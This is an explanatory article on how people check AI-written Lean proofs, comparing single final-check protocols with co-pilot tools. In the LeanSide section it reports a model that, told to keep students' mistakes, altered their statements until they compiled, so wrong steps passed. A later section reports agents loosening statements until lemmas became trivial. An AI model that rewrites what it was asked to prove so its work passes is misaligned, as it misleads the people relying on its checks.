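# Human Verification of AI-Written Proofs: Single Final Checks and Co-Pilot Designs

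## What a proof assistant checks and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, down to the axioms. For decades people wrote the proofs for these programs by hand, which took so long that few people did it. Language models now write them too, often with little help. The program can determine whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted to prove, so a person still has to check that. Some protocols limit the person to a single check at the end, while other ways of working keep the person involved throughout. The guarantees of either approach depend on exactly what the program checks.

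### Lean, its kernel and its axioms

Mathematicians mostly use the proof assistant Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives a short history of Lean and its rivals, including Isabelle and Rocq. A formal proof here is one written in the proof assistant's language, with every step spelled out so that a program can check it.

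Lean first translates what the user typed into a much simpler core language. A small program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the result. In the core language a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the type claimed for it. Hardly anyone writes these objects directly. Users write tactics, commands like "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and each tactic builds a piece of the object. According to the Lean Language Reference, the system's official manual, a bug in a tactic does not threaten Lean's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

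The same reasoning covers proofs by language models, and it is why the two technologies fit together so well. A model may guess, hallucinate, or run into ten thousand dead ends on the way to a proof. None of that matters if the kernel accepts what comes out. As *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains, anyone who wants to believe the proof can ignore errors in the search and rely on the checker alone. (The checker is software as well, and Lean has had at least one soundness bug.)

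Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third makes related objects equal once a mathematician decides to treat them as the same, as with the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. Lean's logic is fairly conventional for the field. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory plus an assumption about infinitely many very large infinite sets is consistent.

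Users can add axioms to Lean, including false ones. The manual's chapter on *Axioms* shows how a false axiom yields a two-line "proof" that 2 = 5. A more common problem is the placeholder `sorry`, which a person or a model can write in place of a missing step. Lean then treats the step as done, using a special axiom that can prove anything. Lean warns about a `sorry` in the theorem at hand. But according to the manual's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows tick marks next to a proved theorem even if an earlier lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem uses, directly or through its lemmas. If the list contains only the three standard axioms, the theorem doesn't depend on a `sorry` or an added axiom.

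### Mathlib and its reviewers

Most proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. The theorems need no human trust beyond trust in the kernel, but the definitions do. If Mathlib's definition of a prime number were wrong, the kernel would still accept correct proofs that used it, but every theorem about "primes" would be about something else.

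People therefore review the definitions. The Lean community's *Mathlib's values* calls the correctness of definitions perhaps the most important thing a reviewer checks, because Lean can confirm only that a contributor has defined something. Reviewers also ask for lemmas that put a new definition to use, since a definition with the expected consequences is more likely to be the intended one. Few people do this work. In *Growing mathlib*, a 2025 talk, Rothgang counted 53 reviewers, 26 of them maintainers. Only maintainers may add a contribution to the library, according to the community's *Pull Request Review Guide*.

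So even Mathlib, the most trusted part of the Lean world, depends on people reading its definitions. Experts read them carefully, and thousands of users then work with them and would probably notice a bad one. A theorem that needs concepts outside Mathlib lacks this protection. Its author, or the author's language model, must supply the missing definitions, which can run to thousands of lines.

### Five things to keep apart

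Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely, for a claim, for its proof, and for the idea behind both. With AI-written proofs the looseness causes trouble, and it helps to separate five things. Fermat's Last Theorem has all of them:

- What the mathematician means. This is the intended claim, which exists in somebody's head before anyone writes it down well or badly.
- The informal statement, which is the theorem in ordinary mathematical language. Here: if n is a whole number greater than 2, then no three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.
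- The informal proof, for human readers. Andrew Wiles's, from 1995, ran to 129 pages.
- The formal statement, which is the theorem in the proof assistant's language, including every definition it relies on. For Fermat this takes a line or two on top of Mathlib.
- The formal proof. In August 2026 Claude, the language model of the company Anthropic, produced one in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

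A result is only as good as the links between these, and the kernel checks one of them.

| Link | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The informal statement expresses what the mathematician means | The judgement of a person who knows the intention |
| The informal proof establishes the informal statement | Human readers, who sometimes miss errors |
| The formal statement has the same meaning as the informal statement | The judgement of a person who can read both |
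| The formal proof establishes the formal statement | The kernel |
| The formal proof follows the argument of the informal proof | Human comparison, though the formal result stands without it |

A formal statement is faithful if it has the same meaning as the informal one, and a misformalisation if it does not. Most of the difficulty with AI-written proofs is in telling these apart, but the first link in the table can also fail. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how well models translate statements into Lean, includes an informal statement that was false because it left out a condition that something be nonempty. Human reviewers accepted a formal version that translated the statement literally and so was also false. Another version, which added the missing condition and made the statement true, was rejected. The literal version is faithful to the text, but the repaired one is probably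 closer to what the mathematician meant. No program could have determined which to keep, because the text did not include the mathematician's intention.

### A mis-stated Fermat

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives a compact example of a misformalisation in *“…and the proof is checked in Lean”* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. It is a two-line definition in Lean. Spread over four lines, with a comment on each, it looks like this:

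```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=   -- define a statement of this name:
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ,                   -- for all natural numbers a, b, c, n,
    n ≥ 3 →                        -- if n is at least 3, then
      a^n + b^n ≠ c^n              -- aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ
```

Lean compiles this because a definition of a statement only has to be grammatical and combine objects of the right types. The word `Prop` marks it as a statement, something that could be true or false. The definition contains no proof, and Lean doesn't require one.

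This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which some mathematicians start at 1 and others at 0. Lean starts them at 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Setting a = 0 and b = c also gives a counterexample for every n > 2. The informal statement rules out zero with the word "positive", and Mathlib's version does so by requiring a, b and c to be nonzero.

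Buzzard's example is relatively harmless because the faulty statement claims too much. No proof of it can exist, so anyone who tried to prove it would fail and, with luck, go back and find the zero. A faulty statement that claims too little is worse, because it may be easy to prove. The kernel will rightly accept the proof, whatever the theorem is called, and a reader who trusts the name will believe that a hard theorem has been proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a checklist for people who announce machine-checked results, warns that anybody can write a complicated formula and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine the natural numbers so that a line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

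Mathlib already contains a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that its maintainers have checked. Anthropic used a program to compare it with the formal statement in Claude's proof and found that the two matched. This comparison still relies on the human judgement the maintainers made earlier, when they read Mathlib's version and found it faithful. A new research theorem usually has no approved version to compare with. For those cases, the community's checklist includes having a Lean expert confirm that the formal statement corresponds to the claim.

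Researchers already use AI models to do the expert's job. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proving in theoretical computer science, GPT-5.5 writes the formal statement, and a separate run of the same model translates it back into English without having seen the original. A panel of six AI jurors then compares the back-translation with the original, and a further vote checks whether the formal statement can be satisfied without its intended content. This surely catches mistakes, but the result is still an opinion, and AI opinions can be inconsistent. *Beyond Compilation* examined ten pairs of formal statements where GPT-5.2, acting as judge, had accepted one member of the pair and rejected the other. In nine of the ten, Lean could prove the two members equivalent by unfolding definitions or matching up their hypotheses and conclusions. In one pair, the two statements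 had identical text, but the judge had given one a 10 and the other a 2.

### Autoformalisation and the two designs

Autoformalisation is the use of an AI system to translate informal mathematics into a proof assistant's language. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 years of human labour before autoformalisation worked. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) recalls that autoformalising a paper was "far from trivial" in February 2026. By November, Taylor was offering instructions to any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came out in September and "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

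Formal proofs have become easy to produce, but the faithfulness of their statements has not kept pace. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, complain that in a large batch of AI-written results that OpenAI released in October, many of the informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways". Somebody has to catch these differences, and there are two broad ideas about when and how.

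In a final-check design, the person's only task is to compare the informal statement with the formal one, once, at the end. The models find and formalise the proof, and the kernel checks it, so the person doesn't have to follow the argument. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) proposes a protocol of this kind. The appeal is how little the person has to read, which for Fermat's Last Theorem would be a line or two instead of 13 million. The check may also require only modest skill. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough to check with confidence that the formal versions of Taylor's own papers were correct, though this confidence is not a measured error rate.

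In a co-pilot design, a person directs the proof, and the model suggests, drafts or completes parts of it. Le Duc and Liberti use "co-pilot" for an earlier system in which the human directs the investigation and can ask AI agents for suggestions. Taylor's "semi-autoformalization", where a human guides the definitions and statements while the model writes the code, is a looser version. Because the person sees the formal statement take shape, they have many chances to notice problems. This takes time, and the design doesn't require the person to compare the finished formal statement with the original afresh.

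Both designs use the same kernel, so with the same checks on axioms they provide the same assurance that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. They differ in what the person has to do. Le Duc and Liberti can prove their protocol correct only by assuming that neither the human nor the proof assistant ever makes a mistake, but people do make mistakes when they read formal statements. They may approve a misformalisation, which leads to a false acceptance, where the result that circulates is wrong or is not the one somebody meant. They may also reject a correct and faithful result, which is a false rejection. What does each design guarantee if the person never errs, and how much of that guarantee remains if the person sometimes does?

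## The single final check and its correctness proof

The guarantee of a final-check design is simple if nobody makes a mistake. Le Duc and Liberti state it as a proposition and prove it in one sentence. Their October 2025 protocol keeps the human part about as small as possible, so it is easy to see what the guarantee covers. Their results with the protocol are much less reliable than the proposition.

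### From conjecture to formal proof

Copies of GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, do most of the work. Some act as provers and others as verifiers, and only their instructions differ. The protocol runs like this:

1. A person supplies an informal statement T, such as an open conjecture.
2. The prover writes an informal proof P.
3. The verifier accepts P or rejects it. If it rejects P, it names the flaw and the place where the flaw occurs.
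4. After a rejection, a fresh prover receives T, the failed proof and the objection, and tries again. In the experiments this loop ran at most 15 times before the system gave up.
5. Once the verifier accepts, the prover translates P into a formal proof π in Lean.
6. A person checks that the premises and conclusion of π correctly restate those of P.
7. Lean checks π.

The protocol accepts the result only if the person and Lean both do.

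Each copy of GPT-5 works for only one turn, because a single long conversation would fill the model's context window. Le Duc and Liberti also suspected that a prover given the whole history would be slow to try new ideas. They wanted to run many provers and verifiers in parallel, but could afford only one prover and two verifiers.

The order of the last two steps is a little odd, because a person might spend an afternoon comparing statements before Lean rejects the accompanying formal proof. Running Lean first would save that effort without changing the guarantee, since the person and Lean must both accept in either order.

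### The proposition

Proposition 3.1 assumes that neither the person nor the proof assistant is ever wrong. Under that assumption, if the protocol accepts an informal proof P of T together with a formal proof π, then π is a valid formal proof of T.

The person accepted, so the premises and conclusion of π mean the same as those of T. Lean accepted, so valid steps lead from those premises to that conclusion. Therefore π proves T.

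Le Duc and Liberti call the proposition "almost trivial", and it is. Its proof doesn't rely on the GPT-5 verifier, so the model could hallucinate at every stage and the proposition would still hold. The loop only affects how often the protocol produces something to check. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that the protocol will prove every provable conjecture, because the loop may run out of rounds or the translation into Lean may fail.

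The assumption about the person, on the other hand, covers a lot, because "premises and conclusion" has to include every definition they rely on.

The proposition also doesn't establish that P is valid. The person compares only the beginning and end of the argument, and Lean doesn't check the informal proof, so P could contain a fatal mistake in the middle that π happens to avoid. Le Duc and Liberti point this out and give it as their reason for stating such an easy result. Their description of the protocol is less careful, since it counts P as valid once π passes both checks, even though passing them doesn't establish this.

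### Why the human task is so small

Most earlier systems were either fully automated or co-pilots, such as Lean Copilot, that need a person throughout. In the fully automated systems, a model writes a proof and its Lean version, and nobody checks whether the two are about the same theorem. Le Duc and Liberti wanted most of the labour savings of automation without its main danger, so they kept a single human check, at the end.

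They worried about a formal proof that Lean correctly accepts but whose premises differ from those of the informal theorem. They thought this unlikely, but wrote that wide acceptance of such a proof would be "catastrophic". People tend to trust anything labeled "formally certified", so hardly anyone would look for the mistake. Comparing the formal and informal premises and conclusions is meant to catch this mismatch. Reading the whole informal proof as well would teach a person more, but it wouldn't make the formal result any more certain.

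The protocol keeps any valid formal proof of the right theorem, even if the model hallucinated the informal proof, hallucinated again while translating it, and arrived at a valid proof by chance. Le Duc and Liberti, who designed the protocol, like this side effect and compare such accidents to the flashes and dreams in which mathematicians sometimes find their ideas. They also advise saving every valid proof, because the model's output varies from run to run and the system may never find the same proof again.

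### What the protocol produced in 2025

The first test was the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. The system solved five, as many as specialised models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved. It needed nine rounds for Problem 1, the easiest for humans, and only three for Problem 3.

The second test used open research questions from *Conjectures about Primes and Cyclic Numbers* (Cohen, 2025), which proposed 66 conjectures, most of them about numbers that behave somewhat like primes. A positive integer n is cyclic if it shares no factor above 1 with φ(n), the number of positive integers up to n that share no factor above 1 with n. For instance, 15 is cyclic because φ(15) is 8, but 9 is not, because φ(9) is 6, which shares the factor 3 with 9. Every prime is cyclic, and Cohen asked which facts and conjectures about primes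 carry over to cyclic numbers.

Finally, in "research mode", the system got a one-line goal, such as "improve gradient descent in machine learning", came up with its own conjectures, and then tried to settle them.

| Problems | Tried | Proof or refutation offered | Lean certificate marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Olympiad | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cohen's conjectures | 66 | 22 | 5 |
| Own conjectures on gradient descent | 14 | 5 | 0 |
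| Own conjectures on weighted graphs | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Own conjectures on sphere packing | 13 | 5 | 0 |

The last column matters most because Proposition 3.1 applies only to results with a formal proof. Most of these results had been through only the loop of provers and verifiers.

Three weeks before the joint paper, Le Duc published an account of the same 22 conjectures of Cohen's under the name Duc Hieu Le. *Conjectures About Cyclic Numbers* (Le, 2025) lists 16 as proved and 6 as refuted, while the joint paper lists 17 and 5, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

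The number theorist Carl Pomerance had already settled some of the conjectures in letters to Cohen, and his paper *Patterns for Cyclic Numbers* takes up several. Five of these were among the system's 22 successes, so the other 17 were previously open.

Le Duc and Liberti were still carrying out the human part of the protocol when they published. They warned that many of the proofs should not be trusted yet, though the ones they printed looked correct to them. Neither Lean nor any expert in the three fields had checked the research-mode proofs.

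The caution was justified, because one of the research-mode theorems they print is false. It concerns gradient descent, which looks for the lowest point of a function f by repeatedly stepping downhill, and an "implicit" variant that uses the slope at the point where the step lands. According to the theorem, when f is averaged over the two methods' current positions, the drop in this average never grows from one step to the next, for any differentiable convex f, any step size and any two starting points.

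One counterexample uses step size 2 and the function f(x) = x²/2 for x ≥ −1/2 and f(x) = −x/2 − 1/8 for x < −1/2. Gradient descent from x = 1 goes to −1 and then to 0, where f takes the values 1/2, 3/8 and 0. The implicit method, started at 0, stays at 0. The averages of the two methods' function values are 1/4, 3/16 and 0, so the drop grows from 1/16 to 3/16. The error in the printed proof is a minus sign where a standard identity has a plus. Both GPT-5 verifiers missed the error. Lean would have rejected the proof, but nobody had formalized the theorem in Lean.

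### When the informal proof is wrong

For Cohen's conjectures, the paper's table records whether the informal proof and the Lean certificate are each correct. Le Duc and Liberti made both assessments, with the caveat that they aren't specialists in this part of number theory. For Conjecture 14, they marked the informal proof incorrect but the Lean certificate derived from it correct, a case the proposition allows for.

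A Lean certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't protect someone who takes a lemma from the informal proof. Errors in informal proofs still matter because mathematicians read these proofs to learn why something is true, and they borrow lemmas and methods from them.

Conjecture 41 shows how this could go wrong. It took all 15 rounds, the most of any conjecture in the set, and the paper prints its informal proof. The table marks both the proof and the certificate as correct. The proof needs to show that the gap between consecutive cyclic numbers can't be too large. It defines a distance Δ that is at least as large as the gap, and shows that Δ times a certain slope is at least 1. From this it concludes that Δ is *at most* 1 divided by the slope, but the inequality actually implies that Δ is *at least* that large, which puts no upper limit on the gap.

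The proof's final bound is also false. Under it, the gap after any sufficiently large cyclic number c would be at most a constant times log log log c. But a number n divisible by the square of a prime is never cyclic, because that prime also divides φ(n). By the Chinese remainder theorem, the numbers up to roughly e^(2k log k) include k consecutive numbers that are each divisible by the square of a different prime. Gaps of length k therefore appear far too early for the bound to hold. The conjecture itself may still be true, but anyone who trusted the certificate and quoted the bound would be wrong.

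### Proofs of something less than the conjecture

A different problem arises when the system proves a weaker theorem than the one it was given. Conjecture 6 says that for every positive integer n there is a cyclic number between n² and (n+1)². Cohen had checked this up to n = 9998. The system's proof shows that it holds for every n beyond some threshold, but not how large that threshold is. Le Duc and Liberti acknowledge that the conjecture as Cohen stated it remains open, although Le had presented it as settled.

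Yet the table marks both the informal proof and the Lean certificate for Conjecture 6 as correct. This is consistent with its definition of a correct certificate as one that matches the premises and conclusion of the informal *proof*. The protocol assumes that these are the same as the premises and conclusion of T, but for Conjecture 6 they weren't. Someone comparing π with P could find a perfect match and miss that both say "for all sufficiently large n" where Cohen wrote "for every n". The person should therefore compare the formal statement with the original conjecture, in its author's words, and not with the version at the top of the model's proof.

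The slip is easy to make even without a model. Le Duc and Liberti list Conjecture 2, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two cyclic numbers, among the conjectures Pomerance had settled. But the Pomerance result that Cohen quotes again covers only sufficiently large numbers.

The system refuted Conjecture 59 with a single exception, though the interesting part of the conjecture was about large numbers. Le Duc and Liberti describe the refutation as formally correct but "unsatisfactory to any human mathematician". Comparing the statements wouldn't help here, because the refutation does refute what Cohen wrote.

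### Cited steps as axioms

The certificates were also weaker than the word suggests. Formal proofs have to justify everything, including results that a human author would cite, and in 2025 this was often too much work. Le Duc and Liberti therefore told Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to turn any step it could find by a web search into an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof.

The proof of Conjecture 41 begins by citing a formula by Paul Pollack that estimates how many cyclic numbers there are up to x, with several terms and exact constants. This shortcut was meant for such steps, since proving the formula in Lean would be a separate project, while stating it as an axiom might take a few lines. But the proof then depends on those lines being correct. If a model drops a condition or miscopies a constant, the axiom may be false, and Lean cannot detect the error.

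Even when every axiom is true, the formal proof shows only that T follows from the cited results. The axioms are extra premises, so a person who follows the protocol strictly should find that π assumes more than T does and reject it. If they accept it anyway, they are vouching for each cited result and its translation into Lean, which is a much bigger job than comparing one theorem statement. The proof of Conjecture 41 includes a false limit on gaps, which Lean can't have derived from its three standard axioms. If the certificate follows the printed argument, at least one of its added axioms must be false.

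A certificate for another of Cohen's conjectures illustrates the alternative. Conjecture 66 concerns numbers n for which n and 2n + 1 are both cyclic. It implies that no stretch of consecutive numbers contains more of them than the equally long stretch starting at 1. Ibarra (2026), in *A counterexample to a subadditivity conjecture of Cohen*, found ten such numbers from 1 to 31 but eleven from 3929 to 3959. The Lean proof depends only on the three standard axioms. Its definitions are short and built from Mathlib's, so a person can check in minutes that they match Cohen's. Cohen had searched by computer well beyond 3959 without finding a counterexample, and has since confirmed that the search code contained an error.

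Ibarra's result is much easier to formalise than Conjecture 41, of course. It needs only a finite calculation, with no deep theorems to cite.

### The "minimal" task, then and now

In this protocol, the person is only supposed to read two statements and say yes or no, but Le Duc and Liberti reported that the human part was still very time-consuming. GPT-5 was bad at turning its own proofs into Lean, so in all but a handful of cases a person had to write the Lean code almost from scratch. This slow formalisation by hand, which the design was supposed to avoid, explains both the axiom shortcut and the many empty cells in the tables. The 2025 experiments also provide very little evidence about how well a single final check works, because the person who compared the statements had often written one of them.

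Autoformalisation has since removed most of this work. According to Anthropic, by August 2026 a model could produce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem containing 29,511 theorems. On Lean's public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems, most of which have a known informal proof, Axiom Prover has solved 264. Models also do well on open questions. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a benchmark built on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which a Google DeepMind team had put into Lean. The benchmark accepts only a formal proof of the conjecture or of its negation, and the best model settled 147. The 2025 protocol had produced five certificates out of 66, and some of the five may have relied on borrowed axioms.

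The OEIS benchmark also fixes the formal statement before the model tries to prove or refute it. The logic of Proposition 3.1 still applies, since its proof doesn't depend on when the comparison happens. Fixing the statement first prevents the model from weakening "for every n" to "for all sufficiently large n" while it works on the proof. But any mistake in the statement is passed to every model that attempts it, and because a refutation counts as a success, a model may succeed easily by refuting a carelessly formalised conjecture.

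People still do much of this remaining work. *LEAP* (2026), which describes a system for proving theorems in Lean, thanks four people for writing the formal statements of its Olympiad problems, one of whom also supplied the statements for all its Erdős problems. In other cases, nobody has done the work yet. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, describes a 2026 release that names its twelve main formal statements, so a person checking the translation can read those instead of 249 pages. When the post appeared, the release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed", and peer review had not begun.

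## Co-pilot designs and what they guarantee

How well a co-pilot design protects against errors in a proof depends mostly on whether the person and the model work in a proof assistant or in ordinary language. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step, but in ordinary language the person has to check the steps unless somebody adds a formal check. The term "co-pilot" covers both, although a bad step can do far more damage in ordinary language.

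### One proof step inside Lean

Early co-pilots for Lean suggested one tactic at a time. Welleck and Saha (2023), in *LLMSTEP*, describe a simple one. Suppose a user wants to prove that the overlap of two sets, s ∩ t, lies inside s. Lean displays the goal, meaning whatever is left to prove, after the symbol ⊢:

```
s t : Set ℕ
⊢ s ∩ t ⊆ s
```

The user types `llmstep ""`, and LLMStep sends the goal to a language model, along with the facts available at that point. The model returns a handful of candidate tactics, which for this goal might include:

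- `exact Set.inter_subset_left`, which cites the Mathlib lemma for exactly this fact and finishes the proof
- `intro x hx`, which picks an arbitrary element x of the overlap, so that the goal becomes x ∈ s
- `exact hx.1`, which uses a fact named `hx` that doesn't exist yet and therefore causes an error

Lean runs every candidate tactic on the current goal. LLMStep then lists the tactics, using different colours for those that finish the proof, those that work but leave something to prove, and those that fail. When the user clicks on one, LLMStep inserts it into the proof. If a goal remains, the process repeats. A user who already has an idea can type the first few letters of a tactic to get only suggestions that begin with them.

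The default model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Welleck and Saha trained it on examples from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the next tactic. One suggestion took about a tenth of a second on a graphics card but more than eight seconds on a laptop's processor.

*Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) describes a tool that runs the model inside Lean. The tool drops every suggestion that causes an error and shows what would remain to prove after each of the others. It can also search for a complete proof by trying a suggestion, getting further suggestions for the resulting goals, and backtracking from dead ends until it finds a proof or stops without one.

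To measure how much work Lean Copilot saves, Song and colleagues tested it on 168 theorems from *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook for beginners. The textbook's proofs averaged 5.85 tactics. The researchers entered these tactics one by one and let the tool try to finish the proof at each point. On average, Lean Copilot needed 2.08 tactics before it could finish alone, while Aesop, an older search tool with a fixed set of rules, needed 3.86. Lean Copilot proved 107 of the theorems without any tactics from the textbook.

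No people took part in this experiment. The "human" steps came from a book, so the figures measure how much typing the tool could have saved someone who already knew the proof, not how long a person would spend reading suggestions or how often they would pick a bad one.

### Agents that write whole files

Those figures are out of date because agents now write entire proofs. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and Marwaha, 2026) notes that people can now prompt coding agents in ordinary language to write complex proofs in Lean. People now choose definitions, lemmas and targets rather than tactics.

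Lea, an open-source system from Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, is a recent example. The mathematician can interrupt the agent while it is running, edit the Lean code, rewrite part of the plan, or tell it in a chat to change strategy. In a case study, a mathematician used Lea with GPT-5.5 to formalise an identity about partitions. If p(n) is the number of ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order, the identity is

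p(0) + p(1)X + p(2)X² + … = Σ X^(s²) / ((1−X)²(1−X²)²⋯(1−X^s)²),

where the sum runs over s = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The mathematician outlined the argument in a few chat messages. Lea produced a complete proof with the help of 38 sub-agents, which are copies of the model that each take on a limited task.

The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to confirm a definition or an approach that Lea had proposed. Only one point needed a substantial correction. Lea proposed to prove that the coefficients p(n) match a certain count of geometric pieces. The mathematician replied that this was a valid statement but "not what we're after", and repeated the formula exactly as it had appeared in an earlier message.

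An agent like this edits whole files, including statements and definitions, whereas LLMStep suggests tactics that go below the theorem's statement and leave it unchanged. The theorem that Lean finally accepts may therefore differ from the one the person originally approved. For this reason, Lea marks a proof "verified" only after a separate program has run it through the kernel again, compared the statements with the expected ones, and checked the axioms against an approved list.

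Lea's interface for the online editor Overleaf has a further mark for faithfulness, "audited", that only a person can set. The mark disappears if anyone changes the statement, the Lean code or any project file it depends on. This seems a sensible precaution, though Patel and colleagues haven't tested how carefully people read before setting the mark.

### Working in ordinary language

Many mathematicians would rather work in ordinary language. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind workbench where researchers and agents share ideas, literature searches, computations and proofs. In early tests it helped researchers solve open problems. But however good the model is, readers still have to check that an informal proof is correct. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a first-hand account of proving theorems with several AI assistants, reports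 that "every step required rigorous human verification".

Some systems run a formal check in the background. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), the mathematician and several agents plan the proof as a flowchart. Whenever they complete a part, an agent translates the argument into Lean, which checks it. Another agent then combines the parts into one proof in ordinary language, ready for a paper. The person can work without writing Lean, but has to trust that each translation means the same as the original and that the final text matches what Lean checked.

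### LeanSide and its students

The best evidence on how often such translations go wrong comes from a study of undergraduates. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a system for students who don't know Lean and offered it for 13 weeks in a linear algebra course.

A student types a proof into LeanSide or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. LeanSide splits the proof into small steps, turns each claim into a Lean statement, and tries to prove it. It then translates the Lean statement back into English and shows the translation next to the student's step. If Lean accepts a proof of the step, the step turns green. Otherwise the student gets an error message and can revise it. Once all the steps pass, LeanSide checks whether together they prove the theorem.

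The researchers analysed 23 two-hour sessions in which students submitted 137 proofs. Course experts judged 56 of these fully correct. LeanSide rejected more than a quarter of the 56, wrongly reporting an error in 11 and calling another four incomplete. The usual cause of these false rejections was a weak prover. Guo and colleagues had chosen fast models and supported them with a library of lemmas built around the expected solutions, so the prover could fail on an unusual but correct step. Stronger models would probably prevent many of these rejections.

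Unfaithful translations were rarer but more worrying, because they were about ten times as common in incorrect steps as in correct ones, and students most needed an accurate translation when they had made a mistake. The experts found them in 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) and 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%).

Wrong steps turned green mainly because the model corrected students' mistakes while editing their statements to compile in Lean. For example, a student might forget to transpose a matrix and so multiply two matrices whose dimensions don't fit. Lean rejects such a product as ill-formed before any proof is attempted. The model had been told to preserve mistakes, but it also had to produce something that compiled, so it kept editing the statement until the mistake was gone and Lean accepted it. Lean could then prove the corrected statement, and the student's wrong step turned green.

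Students caught most of these cases, agreeing with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. In 11 revisions, they found their own mistake because the English translation differed from what they had written. But the researchers also describe three cases where students overlooked an unfaithful translation, usually because the step was green and they were busy with steps with errors. All three led to wasted revisions.

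LeanSide asks students to confirm every translation before they hand in the assignment. Most students waited to do this until the errors were gone, so they used a system designed for continuous checking almost as a single final check.

The study had no comparison group without LeanSide, so it can't show that the tool improved students' proofs. The exercises were also an easy case because they had known solutions, whereas a research mathematician writes steps for which nobody has prepared lemmas.

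### What the designs guarantee

If nobody makes a mistake about the formal statement, a co-pilot inside Lean gives the same guarantee as in Proposition 3.1 for the final-check design, no matter how badly the person chose the steps.

For example, suppose the goal is "n is even or n is odd", for an arbitrary whole number n. The tactic `left` tells Lean that the user will prove the first half. Lean allows this, and a tool like LLMStep would list it as a working suggestion. But the new goal is "n is even", which nobody can prove for an arbitrary n. The user has to go back and loses some time, but a poor choice of step can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

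A wrong theorem statement is as easy to miss in a co-pilot design as in a final check. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) asked people to formalise the problem "Find all solutions of the congruence 12x ≡ 9 (mod 15)" and its proof. The solutions are the numbers of the form 5n + 2. One participant proved that every solution has this form but left out the converse, that every number of this form is a solution. The proof was correct, but the theorem was weaker than the problem required.

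When a proof is written in ordinary language, a bad step that the person misses becomes part of the accepted proof, and the theorem may be false. Adding a formal check helps, but each step might be mistranslated into the formal language. This matters less if the person only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Once Lean has checked a complete formal proof of the theorem, a mistranslated step doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, but the person's own argument may still be wrong.

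| Where the work happens | What a bad step can do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| In Lean, one tactic at a time | Waste time | The statement, which a person wrote |
| In Lean, with an agent that edits files | Waste time, or change the statement | The final statement and every definition behind it |
| In ordinary language | Make the proof invalid | Every step |
| In ordinary language, with each step translated into Lean | Pass, if the translation has turned it into a different claim | The translation of every step, and of the theorem |

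### What the person notices along the way

If a co-pilot design guarantees no more inside Lean than a single final check does, the best argument for spending the extra human time is that people judge a statement better once they have worked with it. Someone who has spent a week proving lemmas about the definitions has already seen what follows from them, while someone who does only the final check is reading them for the first time. Mathlib's reviewers ask for such lemmas for the same reason.

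When an AI repeatedly fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes about 500 hours of supervised work on the theory of machine learning, which produced some 30,000 lines of Lean. Three false statements got through several rounds of self-assessment by the AI. One bounded the area under a curve by a rectangle in a way that fails if the curve goes up and down. The agent kept reporting a `sorry` and proposing ever bigger rewrites of the proof until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and check it again if a `sorry` persists.

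An unexpectedly easy proof is also a warning. According to *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents often let a statement drift until it is so loose that later lemmas become trivial to prove. A person who expected a hard lemma and gets a one-line proof may well stop to check it. One LeanSide student, unsure why a step had turned green, opened the Lean code and learned from its comments that the step was true because both sides of the equation were zero, not for the reason the student had in mind.

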